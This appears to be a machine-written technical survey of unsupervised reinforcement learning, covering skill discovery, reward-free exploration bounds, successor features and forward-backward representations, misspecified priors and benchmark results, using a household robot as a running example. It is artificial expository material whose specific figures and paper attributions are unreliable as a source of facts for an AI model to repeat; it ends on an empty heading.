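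The number of missing vertices is a poor measure of how much reward the agent loses. Two neighbouring vertices may earn almost the same reward, and many of the 59,049 policies may be optimal only for rewards that no user would choose. The limit applies to an agent that picks one skill and keeps it. A controller that can switch skills at every step can take, in each state, any action that at least one skill takes there, so it can build policies that are not in the set. But it has to learn which skill to use in every state, which removes much of the advantage of having skills.

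For robots with continuous sensor readings, |S| is infinite, so the bound is too. The number of codes the designer provides usually limits these agents instead.

### The average of the skills as a starting point

Mutual information does produce something that is optimal, though it is not one of the skills. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average occupancy ρ̄ is the best place to start adapting if the user's reward may be the worst one possible. They define the cost of adapting from a starting occupancy ρ to a reward r as

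cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of [ max over ρ⁺ of Σ ρ⁺(s) r(s) − Σ ρ*(s) r(s) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ) ].

Here ρ⁺ is the occupancy of the best policy for r, and ρ* is the occupancy the agent settles on after adapting. The difference between the two sums is the regret. The KL term charges the agent for moving away from its starting point, so the agent weighs the reward it would gain against the cost of the change. The theorem is

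min over ρ of max over r of cost(ρ, r) = max over p(z) of I(S; Z),

and the starting point that achieves the minimum is ρ̄. To start there, the agent draws a skill at random from p(z) and follows it.

The proof first solves for the best compromise, ρ*(s) ∝ ρ(s)·exp(r(s)). It then finds the reward that maximizes the cost of reaching a given ρ⁺. This reward is log ρ⁺(s) − log ρ(s), plus any constant, and it makes the cost equal to D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The worst reward is therefore one whose best policy lies farthest from ρ, and the best ρ is the one that minimizes the distance to its farthest vertex. A classic result in information theory shows that this point is the average of the skills with maximum mutual information.

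In the three-room house, the average ρ̄ is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and the penalty for the worst reward is 0.31. The penalty for reaching the attic policy, which the robot never learned, is only 0.04. In general, any vertex that the skills leave out is at most as far from the average as the skills are.

The theorem assumes that the agent starts from the average, but Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Task Adaptation from Skills* that most practical methods start from one of the skills. For the household robot, reaching the attic policy from either skill costs 0.42, more than nine times as much as from the average. For a user who wants time in the kitchen, starting from a skill can be better, because one of the skills already does that perfectly.

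Yang and colleagues therefore measure how far the optimal policy can be from the nearest skill, and show that high mutual information does not guarantee that this distance is small. If more than |S| vertices lie equally far from the average, several sets of skills have the same maximum mutual information, and one of them may contain two nearly identical skills. To choose between the sets, they propose scoring each one by how easily an observer can tell its least distinguishable skill from all the others. A higher score can lower the worst-case distance, though their argument assumes a large state space and users whose optimal policies lie far from the average.

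Eysenbach and colleagues call the assumed form of adaptation idealised. It corresponds to one exact step of natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a change by its effect on a distribution, here the state occupancy. The robot would have to shift its time from the kitchen to the attic directly, but a real robot can change only the weights of its network, and it has to explore to learn how changing them affects where it goes. The theorem leaves out this exploration, the estimation of occupancies and the updating of the weights, which make up most of what a user would experience as slow learning. The analysis also gives every skill its own parameters, whereas real skills share one network that may be unable to represent some policies.

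The guarantee also covers only the worst case. Like the uniform search in the previous section, ρ̄ protects against the least favourable user. A designer who knew which rewards were common could choose a start that does better on average, just as the square-root rule improves on uniform search.

### Exploration data for any reward

An agent that keeps its pretraining data can be prepared for every reward, unlike one that keeps only the skills. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* proves this for environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The aim is a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

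The algorithm takes each state and each time step in turn and gives the agent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary learning algorithm then finds policies that reach the state as often as possible, and the agent tries random actions once it is there. Next, the agent repeatedly picks a policy at random from all those found, follows it and records what happens. It uses this record to estimate the probability of each transition. When the user's reward arrives, a planner computes a policy from these estimates.

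Some states are almost impossible to reach. If the best policy for getting into a crawl space succeeds once in a million episodes, the robot cannot collect enough data about the crawl space. It doesn't need that data, because a place reached so rarely contributes almost nothing to any policy's expected reward. The proof leaves out such states and guarantees good data about the rest.

This approach practises on rewards for single states, as did one that failed as a way to find skills. It succeeds here because the agent uses the resulting policies only to gather data. A transition table for 10 states and 3 actions contains 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 probabilities, and a planner that knows the reward can use it to compute any of the 59,049 policies. The exploration guarantee does not conflict with the skill-count limit, because the limit applies to finished policies the agent can have ready, not to those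 it can work out later. This flexibility requires the agent to plan after the reward arrives and to have a reward function that the planner can apply to every state.

Preparing for every reward also requires more exploration. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks, the algorithm needs at most H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. The same paper proves that any method needs at least H²S²A/ε². When a single reward is known in advance, H²SA/ε² episodes are enough, so preparing for every reward needs at least S times as many.

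The extra factor comes from how much the agent must know about each action. Suppose a door leads to one of many rooms at random. If the robot knows that the owner values only the attic, it needs to estimate one probability for each way of opening the door. If the owner might later reward any combination of rooms, the robot must know the whole distribution well enough to predict the total probability of every combination. The number of samples this takes grows with the number of rooms. The proof of the lower bound uses an environment with many such doors.

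Later work settled how the amount of exploration needed depends on episode length. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) noted that the gap between the upper and lower bounds could be huge when episodes are long, and that nobody knew whether long episodes made the problem fundamentally harder. Other researchers lowered the upper bound to H⁴S²A/ε² and then to H³S²A/ε². Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove a lower bound of the same order for environments whose transition probabilities may differ from one time step to the next, so no method can do better in those environments except by constant and logarithmic factors.

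With 10 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 7.5 million episodes for reward-free exploration, compared with 750,000 for one known reward. Both numbers are rough because they omit constants, but their ratio implies that reward-free exploration takes fewer episodes than starting again for each reward once there are more than about ten rewards.

Ridel and Cohen also consider an agent that knows in advance that the user's reward will come from a fairly short list, whose length grows only polynomially in S, A and H. The leading term then falls to H³SA/ε², the same as for a single reward. Even a loose assumption about what users might want can therefore remove the extra factor of S. Their algorithm reuses its samples, whereas earlier methods restarted learning for many different exploration rewards, so it improves on an earlier algorithm mainly when ε is not extremely small.

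All these guarantees need a finite list of states that is short enough to visit thoroughly. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) tested several methods that seek novelty or try to predict everything, though not the algorithms with the guarantees above, on a simulated ant whose state has 29 dimensions and can't be listed this way. The methods failed to explore all the positions the ant could reach. An ant can always find a new combination of joint angles, so an agent that values every new state equally can keep finding new states without moving to a new position.

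### Do later methods escape the limit?

METRA aims to cover less of the environment but to choose better which parts it covers. Mutual information doesn't depend on how far apart states are, so two skills can maximize it by reaching neighbouring floor tiles. Park and colleagues replace the KL divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. They measure the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps between them, called the temporal distance.

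In practice, METRA learns a map φ from states to points in a small space, and each skill code z is a direction in that space. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

where φ may change by at most 1 in a single step. Over an episode the rewards add up to the total distance travelled in the direction z. Two points can be far apart on the map only if the agent needs many steps to get from one to the other, so the map keeps the differences that take longest to cross. For the household robot that would be getting from the cellar to the attic, and probably not how it holds its gripper.

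Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned to move in varied ways on a four-legged robot and a humanoid that saw only camera images. When a controller selected among the frozen skills to solve five new tasks, METRA's skills performed best or nearly best on all of them. Most of these tests required the agent to reach a location, which is what METRA trains it to do. Park and colleagues say that METRA covers the states only approximately and may miss some leg poses. METRA also treats the distance between two states as the same in both directions, which is too cautious where going one way is much easier than going back.

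Researchers disagree about why METRA works. *METRA* presents the change of distance as the main improvement, an idea that *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) had also used to make skills travel farther from the start. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) points out that METRA's program enforces the limit on φ only on average. It shows that METRA therefore learns φ by approximately maximising mutual information, and that the policy's reward equals a bound on mutual information plus a term that encourages exploration. The paper's simpler method, based on this analysis, performed about as well on six control tasks, which suggests that the exploration term matters more than abandoning mutual information. However, these results don't show that METRA is limited to |S| skills, because the counting argument applies only to policies that exactly maximise the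 mutual information between skills and single states.

Yang and colleagues solve the vertex discovery problem in theory. If an agent maximises the sum of the Wasserstein distances between its skills, every skill lies at a vertex, and the skills no longer have to be equally far from their average. In one example, this finds all five vertices, while maximising mutual information finds only three. In other cases, several skills end up at the same vertex. Their second method avoids duplicates by learning one skill at a time, placing each new skill as far as possible from every mixture of the existing ones. The farthest point is always a vertex, and it must be a new one, because a vertex the agent already has is at distance zero from the existing skills.

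This method needs as many rounds as there are vertices to find them all, and one skill for each vertex. With 59,049 vertices and an hour of training per skill, the robot would need almost seven years. An agent could stop early and keep the most distinct skills, but skills that are far from each other are not necessarily close to what the user wants. Yang and colleagues give an example in which skills that are farther apart do not make adaptation easier. They also acknowledge that choosing how to measure the distance between states may require strong prior knowledge.

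METRA's choice of temporal distance is one such assumption, and later work has kept or refined it. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on METRA's reward and adds the environment's symmetries to the agent's representation of its skills. The agent could then avoid learning mirror images of a behaviour separately, but it still would not have a policy for every reward. METRA's map had only two dimensions for the ant and the humanoid and four for the four-legged robot, so every skill it learned there maximises movement along some direction in that small space. If a user's reward depends on something the map leaves out, such as the position of one leg, none of the skills was trained to pursue it.

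## What happens when the agent's learned features cannot express the user's reward?

An agent that reconstructs rewards from learned features has a policy for every weighting of those features, so it is not limited to a fixed number of skills. But it pursues only the part of the user's reward that the features can express, no matter how much the user cares about the rest.

### From a reward to a policy in one step

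Successor features predict how much of each feature the agent will accumulate. With features φ and weights w, they are

ψ(s, a, w) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

for an agent that starts in s₀ = s, takes action a, and then follows its policy for w. When the reward is w·φ(s), the expected return is w·ψ(s, a, w), so the policy for w takes the action that makes this number largest. During pretraining the agent draws many values of w, treats each w·φ(s) as a self-generated task, and improves its predictions and policies together.

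The user then states the reward for a sample of states, 5,120 of them in the experiments of *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*. The regression chooses the weights that minimise the average of

(r(s) − w·φ(s))²

over the sample, and the agent runs the policy for those weights.

Forward-backward representations learn their features along with their policies. They fit a product, F(s, a, z)·B(s′), to the discounted time the agent will spend in state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy selected by the code z, divided by how common s′ is in the data. Averaging this ratio times the reward at s′ over the data gives the expected return, which equals F(s, a, z)·z if z is the average of B(s)r(s) over the data. So the agent computes z from the user's reward and takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z.

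*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theorem that if the product is exact for every code, the agent has an optimal policy for every bounded reward. An environment with N states always allows an exact product when B(s′) has N entries, because B can then identify each state. A robot has far more states than the 50 or so entries that such systems typically use, so the product is an approximation and B works like a limited list of features.

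*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* compares the methods in a four-room grid with 104 cells, which is small enough to compute every error exactly. Successor features earned less reward because they could not fully express the user's reward function, but this loss vanished as the number of features grew. Forward-backward representations avoided this loss but lost a comparable amount because the product of the forward and backward representations was inexact. Adding features also increased the error from imperfect learning in both methods.

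### A penalty that disappears

Suppose the household robot can raise and lower its body, and its two features are forward speed and body height. Its owner wants it to work fast but to keep away from people, so her reward is

speed − 2 × nearness.

All the quantities have mean 0 and variance 1 over the recorded data, and height is uncorrelated with the other two. Nearness is not one of the agent's learned features.

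If nearness is uncorrelated with speed, the regression gives speed a weight of 1 and height a weight of 0, so the robot maximises speed alone. The owner's reward has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and the fitted reward accounts for 1 of that, missing 80% of the variance.

The robot's cameras may show it exactly where everybody is, and its policies take the full state as input. But none of the practised rewards depended on nearness, so no policy learned to keep its distance. The regression weights alone determine which policy is used, and a term that is uncorrelated with the features does not change them. Making the penalty on nearness ten times larger would therefore have no effect. An owner who wanted the robot to seek people out, and rewarded speed + 2 × nearness, would get the same policy. With perfect training, that policy is optimal for the fitted reward, but the method does nothing to make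 it good for the part of the user's reward that the features cannot express.

The result is harder to predict when nearness and speed are correlated in the data. If their correlation is c, the weight on speed is 1 − 2c and the regression leaves a variance of 4(1 − c²) unexplained.

| Correlation of nearness with speed | Fitted reward | Variance lost | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 × speed | 43% | Drives fast |
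| 0 | speed | 80% | Drives fast |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | No preference |
| 0.6 | −0.2 × speed | 98% | Drives slowly |
| 0.9 | −0.8 × speed | 54% | Drives slowly |

If speed and nearness to people have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because the robot drove fastest in busy corridors, the fitted reward favours slowness even though the owner asked for speed. It uses slowness as a proxy for distance because the robot tended to be farther from people when it moved slowly in the recordings. That pattern came from the robot's old behaviour and may not hold under the new policy. If the robot stops beside its owner, with a speed of −1.5 and a nearness of 2, it receives 0.3 under the fitted reward but −5.5 under the owner's.

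At 0.5 the weights should be zero, but with 5,120 labelled states the estimates will be off by about 0.02. The usual forward-backward procedure, as described by Bagatella and colleagues, rescales the code to length 1, which turns this sampling error into a full-strength preference for an arbitrary mixture of speed and height.

### The regression residual as a warning

The regression residual, r(s) − w·φ(s), is the part of the reward that the fit leaves out. An agent can compute it from the labelled states before it acts. In the example, the residual would account for 80% of the reward's variance, and a developer who saw this could refuse to run the policy, add a feature, or train on the full reward.

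A large residual is stronger evidence of a problem than a small one is of its absence. Suppose the owner subtracts 5 whenever the robot comes within a metre of someone, which happened in one recorded state in a thousand, regardless of speed. The penalty has a variance of only 0.025, and the regression leaves 2.4% of the reward's variance unexplained. But the fastest route might pass through a crowded hall. If the robot drives there at a speed of 2 and is close to people half the time, it earns 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 per step, which is worse than driving at average speed through empty rooms.

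*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* bounds the lost return by a constant times the largest residual in any state, plus a term for imperfect training. The regression minimises the average squared residual instead, so it can accept a large error in rare states. The constant is 2/(1 − γ), or 200 when γ = 0.99, so a largest residual of about 5 permits a loss of about 1,000. That bound is too loose to be useful for a robot that could earn at most 200 by driving at a speed of 2 forever.

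Large residuals can also be harmless. If the owner gives one point whenever the robot's speed is in the fastest 10%, and speed follows a normal distribution, a linear fit on speed misses 66% of the variance, but maximising speed still earns every point. The residual also depends on the number of labels, because 50 features can usually fit 50 labelled states exactly, whatever the reward.

The developer needs to know the residual in the states the new policy visits. Collecting reward labels while the robot runs would reveal the problem in the crowded hall within minutes, but the robot would have to be sent into the hall to collect them.

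### Which users does the regression suit?

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, asks what an agent should do if it wants the highest average return over users but can keep only a short code for each reward. Many different rewards then share a code, and therefore a policy. For any fixed policy, the expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards at each state, so the average return over these users equals the return for their average reward. The best policy for a code is therefore the optimal policy for

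r_z(s) = E[r(s) | code = z],

the mean reward among users with that code.

Whether this mean equals the fitted reward depends on the prior over rewards. Ollivier proves that it does under a white-noise prior, in which the reward at each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. Under this prior, the agent is right to drop the remainder, because the weights carry no information about it and it is as likely to be positive as negative at any state.

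Real owners tend to share preferences, including some that the robot's features cannot express. Suppose that 90% of the owners who reward speed also subtract twice the robot's nearness to people, while the other 10% don't care about nearness. If nearness is uncorrelated with the features, all these owners' rewards have the same feature weights, and their mean reward is speed − 1.8 × nearness. A robot pretrained on this prior would keep away from people even though its code contains no information about them. An assumption about users can therefore make up for a missing feature, at least for the majority.

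If 51% of the owners who share a code want the robot in the attic and 49% want it in the cellar, the best policy sends it to the attic and keeps it there. Splitting its time equally would give every owner half of what they want, but would lower the average from 0.51 to 0.50. Ollivier shows that penalising differences in return between users would make the robot spread its time more evenly under the white-noise prior, but notes that it is not obvious how to train most methods this way.

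He derives training procedures for several other priors, which lead to different features. A smooth prior makes large changes in reward between successive states unlikely. Its regression fits changes in reward as well as its level, so the same labelled data can produce different weights. A goal-reaching prior puts all the reward in one randomly chosen state. The features then only have to distinguish states, so for a house with 100 places, a single feature that numbers them from 1 to 100 is enough. That feature fails badly for other rewards. If an owner values places 20 and 80 equally, averaging the feature gives 50, and the robot goes there.

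A scattered prior assigns random rewards to several randomly chosen states. With one state it is the goal-reaching prior, and as the number of states grows it approaches white noise.

A white-noise prior can produce very narrow features, even though it sounds like the most cautious assumption. Ollivier analyses an agent that has a single feature and can reach any state and stay there, with γ close to 1. The optimal feature is zero everywhere except at two states, so the agent compares the rewards at those two and goes to the better one. In the house with 100 places, its reward would be on average 0.56 standard deviations higher than that of a robot that picked a place at random. A robot that could check every place would average about 2.5 standard deviations higher than the random one. A smooth prior changes only which two states the agent checks, moving them farther apart because neighbouring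 states have similar rewards.

This analysis also shows that one of the mutual-information methods, Variational Intrinsic Successor Features (VISR), makes an implicit assumption about users' rewards. VISR trains features and policies so that the visited states reveal the code. Ollivier finds that, apart from a difference in scaling, this maximises the average return for users with white-noise rewards, although VISR's designers did not set out to do so.

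Ollivier suggests mixing dense and sparse priors to avoid such narrow features, but says it is unknown how much this would help. He does not test his training procedures experimentally. His results also assume that the user's reward is known exactly as soon as it arrives and that nobody adjusts the policy afterwards. If the agent still has to discover the reward, he expects meta-learning to work better.

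### Practising tasks taken from the data

Most successor-feature methods draw their practice weights uniformly from all directions. Ollivier shows that when the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, white-noise rewards also produce weights that are equally likely to point in any direction, so in that case these methods are using the white-noise prior in practice.

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* argues that such practice becomes uninformative when there are many features. The paper describes each policy by the discounted total of every feature it accumulates, a list of d numbers. Policies differ in these totals, and λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances of the totals along the d main directions in which they differ. If the weights have length 1 and a uniformly random direction, the variance in return between policies, averaged over tasks, is

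(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d.

The environment allows only a limited range of behaviour, so the paper assumes that the λ for each additional feature tends to zero. The average then also tends to zero, and all policies earn nearly the same return on a typical practice task.

Scaling up the rewards by multiplying the weights by √d removes the division by d. It leaves the best policy unchanged because it multiplies every return by the same factor. The small differences shown by the formula therefore don't by themselves make the tasks uninformative. How informative the tasks are depends on the size of these differences relative to the errors in the agent's estimates.

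Rescaling would enlarge many of those errors too. Suppose policies differ in only ten directions. A random list of weights has on average 20% of its squared length in those directions when d is 50, and 1% when d is 1,000. The rest rewards features whose totals hardly depend on the policy, but the network still has to estimate those totals, and its errors can hide the differences between policies. Multiplying the weights by √d does not change these proportions. The paper does not discuss rescaling, so it is unclear how much of the problem it would fix.

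The proposed remedy changes only how the algorithm chooses practice tasks, which now come from recorded behaviour. It cuts stretches of random length from the recordings, adds up the discounted features along each stretch, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. The vector's entries are the feature weights that give that stretch the highest reward. The remedy then fits a smooth distribution to 10,000 of these vectors and draws practice tasks from it.

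The tests used data from the ExORL benchmark, recorded from a novelty-seeking agent, for a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. Each body had four evaluation tasks, such as running, flipping or jumping. Across seven ways of learning features, the new practice tasks improved performance by 20% on average. The paper reports better results in 13 of 15 tests and similar results in the other two, although seven methods on three bodies would make 21 tests. In one comparison, the average score rose from 464 to 579 for the cheetah, from 560 to 611 for the walker, and from 634 to 704 for the four-legged robot. The robot's gain is uncertain because its scores varied so much between runs. With 750 or more features, uniform practice failed almost completely on the cheetah and the walker, while practice from the data still worked.

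The method's results depend heavily on how it cuts the recordings. When it used whole trajectories instead of shorter stretches, the four-legged robot's score fell to 421, well below the result for uniform practice. That robot rarely recovers after a fall, so the totals for a whole trajectory mostly reflect lying on the ground, and practice rewarded the robot for doing that.

### The cost for users who want something new

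The 20% gain was measured on a benchmark whose users want behaviour that the recordings probably contain, at least in pieces. According to the paper, its method may neglect behaviour that is possible but rarely recorded. Mixing in uniformly drawn tasks made almost all the methods perform worse, so the obvious way to protect users with unusual rewards gives ordinary users worse results.

How much an unusual user loses depends on what is missing from the recordings. They may show the household robot driving from the kitchen to the stairs and, on other days, from the stairs to the attic, but never making the whole trip. An agent can join the two parts if it practises a task that requires the whole trip. Uniform practice sometimes includes such a task, but practice from the data may hardly ever include one. If the recordings never show the attic stairs, neither kind of practice can teach the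 robot to climb them.

Rewards for avoiding something are a particular risk. Each practice task rewards what the robot did in some stretch of the recordings. If nearness to people were a feature and the robot had spent all its time among people, many practice tasks would reward nearness and few would penalise it. The agent would then have practised least with weights like the owner's. If nearness is not a feature, better practice tasks do not add it, as the paper acknowledges.

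Sparse data cause a further problem even when the features are adequate. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* finds that forward-backward agents overestimate the value of actions absent from the data, and do so more as the dataset becomes smaller or less varied. In one experiment, the maze dataset contained no leftward actions, and after a million training steps the standard agent could reach neither of two goals. A conservative version, which lowers the estimated value of unseen actions, reached both. In other tests, its advantage grew as the datasets shrank.

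In the same work, agents that continued training on a larger dataset did no better than agents trained on it from scratch, and 250,000 steps of new interaction brought no consistent improvement. A developer who discovers late that the features cannot express the reward may therefore gain little from the earlier pretraining.

### Beyond weighted sums

Some newer methods let the features depend on the reward. Ollivier describes one from earlier work with Cetin and Touati, which computes the code in stages:

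z₁ = average of r(s)φ₁(s), then z₂ = average of r(s)φ₂(s, z₁).

The first stage might detect that the owner rewards speed. The second could then measure what matters to owners of fast robots, such as nearness to people. Two stages can in theory represent any relationship between reward and code, but training still has to find the useful second-stage features, and the code's length is still limited.

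Functional Reward Encoding, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also covers, replaces the regression with a neural network that compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a code. The network trains on a mixture of goal-reaching rewards, weighted sums of features, and rewards from random networks. It can express rewards that no weighted sum can, but different rewards may still get the same code. The training mixture determines which rewards get different codes.

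The framework paper also argues that an agent can immediately return a policy guaranteed to be optimal only if its pretraining has already tied policies to rewards. One recent method learns its representation without practice rewards. It learns only where the recorded behaviour leads, then improves that behaviour once for each new reward. This has worked well in experiments, but the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal. Agents that do offer that guarantee appear to need some prior over rewards.

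Other goals cannot be written as a sum of rewards. An owner might want the robot to divide its time evenly among the rooms, or to imitate how a previous robot divided its time. Bagatella and colleagues use an environment with one state and two actions to show why standard forward-backward agents can miss such goals. If the aim is to use both actions equally often, the best policy chooses between them at random. But every reward has an optimal policy that always picks the same action, and the standard method may learn only such policies.

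Soft FB adds a bonus for random behaviour during pretraining. The length of the code controls how random the policy is, from completely random at zero to deterministic at one. Given the user's goal, the agent tries 1,024 codes, predicts how each policy would spend its time, and keeps the one that best meets the goal. In a simple two-dimensional environment, with a separate network making the predictions, the score for spreading out evenly rose from 0.37 with the standard method to 0.90, while performance on ordinary rewards stayed the same. On a task with a constraint, the score rose from 0 to 0.65, but there were only three runs and their results varied widely. The theoretical guarantee requires unlimited features, and the separate network increases the computation needed for pretraining.

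A search of this kind could also reduce the harm from a missing feature. If the predictions include where people are, the agent can score each policy with the owner's full reward, speed − 2 × nearness, instead of the fitted one. It would then reject a fast policy that runs through the crowded hall. But it could still choose only among policies trained on rewards for speed and height, none of which would slow down or turn aside for a person in the way.

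## How much does performance fall as the user's goals move away from the practised tasks?

An agent that searches most often where practice taught it to look performs worse on average as more users' goals move away from the practised tasks. The size of the drop depends on how many requests have changed, which goals they now involve, and how long the agent has to adapt.

### Measuring the distance

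The total variation distance between two task distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of tasks. If goal g has probability q(g) in practice and p(g) among users, the distance is

½ Σ |p(g) − q(g)|.

The total variation distance between the practised tasks and users' goals is the share of requests that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when users never want anything the agent has practised.

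In the house with 100 places, the robot prepared for owners who make 90% of their requests for ten common places. Under the square-root rule, it needs an average of 20 episodes to find a common place and 180 to find a rare one. If the share of requests for rare places rises from 10% to 50%, the distance is 0.4. The average search then takes 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 180 = 100 episodes.

| Requests for the ten common places | Distance from practice | Search by the prepared robot | Best search without memory | Extra episodes |
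|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 164 | 100 | 64 |

The prepared robot's average rises in a straight line because the time it needs for each place stays the same and only the mix of owners changes. Poor preparation causes at most half of the rise, 20 of the 64 added episodes at a distance of 0.4 and 64 of the 128 at 0.8. The last column lists these extra episodes, which are the regret caused by the mismatch, and they more than triple when the distance doubles. The rest of the rise occurs because the requests become more evenly spread, which makes them harder for any robot to guess. In the last row, all 100 places are equally popular. Uniform search takes 100 episodes whatever the owners want, so beyond a distance of 0.4 the robot would do better without its preparation.

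A robot that remembers where it has looked, and tries the ten common places first, needs 30.5 episodes at a distance of 0.4 and 50.5 at 0.8. No other order would be faster in either case. Another order becomes faster only when each rare place is more popular than each common one. If nobody wanted the ten common places, the robot would need 55.5 episodes, compared with 45.5 for one that skipped them.

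The fall in performance depends on which tasks the requests move to, as well as on the distance. If 40% of requests moved from five of the common places to the other five, the distance would again be 0.4, but the average search would still take 36 episodes. If only 1% moved to a place that a robot without memory never tries, the robot's average search time would be infinite.

### A wrong prior with a limited number of steps

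In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) avoid infinite losses by giving the agent a fixed number of steps, H. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a reward. Each action has a fixed average reward that the agent has to discover. For the household robot, a step would be a whole episode and an action would be a place to end it.

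The agent starts with a prior P′ over the possible average rewards, while the true prior is P. It acts by Thompson sampling: before each step it updates its beliefs, draws one possible set of average rewards from them at random, and takes the action that would be best if that draw were correct. If the average rewards of two actions never differ by more than B, then

loss ≤ 2 · H² · TV(P, P′) · B,

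where TV is the total variation distance and the loss is the difference in expected total reward between starting with P′ and starting with P. The bound holds for priors of any shape and for any number of actions.

The wrong prior changes the agent's action at any given step with an average probability of at most 2 · TV, so it changes the sequence of events over H steps with a probability of at most 2H · TV. The proof multiplies this probability bound by HB, because a changed sequence can reduce the reward by at most B at each of the H steps.

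Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight in the worst case, up to a constant factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, some pairs of priors produce a loss of about H² · TV/2, a quarter of the upper bound. These cases require far more actions than steps and a TV distance far below 1/H.

The square of H appears because the robot can collect reward from an early discovery in every later episode. Suppose a poor prior lowers the robot's chance of finding the right place by ε in each episode. Missing a discovery in the first episode loses up to H episodes of reward, missing one in the second loses up to H − 1, and so on. The total expected loss is about εH²/2 as long as H is short compared with the search time.

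When the owner wants a rare place, the robot that follows the square-root rule wastes 0.8 more episodes than uniform search among the first 20, but 14 more among the first 100. Making the horizon five times as long therefore makes the extra waste about 16 times as large. The difference is 79 among the first 1,000 episodes and never exceeds 80, because by then both robots have almost certainly found the place. Simchowitz and colleagues note that with a very long horizon, the agent only needs a prior that gives the truth some small probability.

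The agent can never lose more than BH in total, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2H), or 0.025 with 20 episodes. The shifts of 0.4 and 0.8 in the house are far above that threshold, so the theorem does not rule out any loss up to BH.

The theorem also requires an agent whose choices change gradually with its beliefs. An agent that picks a certain action whenever its prior gives that action any chance of being best could behave quite differently after a tiny change in the prior. Pretrained networks rarely have an explicit prior, so the theorem is most relevant to agents that have learned a learning procedure, and only as far as that procedure resembles Thompson sampling. It does not cover an agent limited to a few skills or features.

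In one simulation, with six actions and ten steps, the rewards of some actions tended to be high or low together. An agent that estimated both the average rewards and these correlations from 5,000 earlier episodes performed almost as well as one with the correct prior. An agent that estimated only the averages levelled off at a much lower level of performance. A designer who knows how often users want each thing can therefore still have a harmful prior if that prior leaves out which wants tend to occur together.

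### Scores on the benchmark

Experiments with simulated bodies rarely measure how far users' tasks are from what the agent practised, but they do show that the same pretraining helps with some tasks more than others. The benchmark by Laskin and colleagues has twelve tasks. A two-legged walker must stand, walk, run or flip, a four-legged one must stand, walk, run or jump, and an arm must reach one of four positions. The researchers saved each agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of pretraining, then trained every saved copy for 100,000 steps on each task's reward. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

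The eight algorithms fall into three types. Knowledge-based methods reward the agent for reaching situations it cannot predict, data-based methods reward it for visiting a wide spread of states, and competence-based methods, such as DIAYN, teach it distinguishable skills. The best algorithms reached 40–70% of the score of an agent fully trained on the task. When agents received joint positions and speeds directly, an agent with no pretraining did about as well as most of the pretrained ones. When agents saw only camera images, the agent with no pretraining did worse, which suggests that much of the benefit of pretraining came from learning to interpret the images.

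Competence-based methods did worst overall. Laskin and colleagues suspect these methods had too few skills. DIAYN, for example, had only 16 codes to represent them. Episodes in this benchmark also continue after the body falls, so an agent can use its codes for different ways of lying on the ground. Many earlier tests ended the episode at a fall, which gave the agent a hint about what its users wanted.

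The table gives average scores on three tasks for agents with direct sensing. Random network distillation (RND) is a knowledge-based method that rewards the agent wherever one network fails to predict the output of a second, random network.

| Task | Method | No pretraining | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walk | RND | 229 | 229 | 498 | 644 | 826 |
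| Four-legged walk | DIAYN | 229 | 193 | 218 | 525 | 406 |
| Two-legged flip | RND | 538 | 581 | 685 | 610 | 515 |
| Two-legged flip | DIAYN | 538 | 352 | 380 | 338 | 381 |
| Arm, top left | RND | 116 | 141 | 121 | 136 | 111 |
| Arm, top left | DIAYN | 116 | 26 | 29 | 12 | 11 |

Longer pretraining with RND more than tripled the four-legged robot's walking score. For the flip, RND helped most after 500,000 steps of pretraining and no longer helped after 2 million. On the arm, agents pretrained with DIAYN did far worse than agents with no pretraining. Laskin and colleagues looked at 18 combinations of method type, body and kind of sensing, and in nine of them longer pretraining did not help or did harm. They think this may be the biggest drawback of the methods they tested.

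The paper's ranking of individual algorithms is less reliable. It names two data-based methods, APT and ProtoRL, as the leaders with direct sensing after 2 million steps, but in its detailed results RND beats both on all eight tasks for the walking robots.

More recent experiments suggest that the decline is not inevitable. Pappalardo's agent kept improving with more pretraining, and many of Keller and colleagues' agents matched ones trained on the task's reward from the start. But both studies used different tests and ways of adapting, so their scores cannot show how much of the earlier decline came from the practice tasks.

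### Starting closer to the middle

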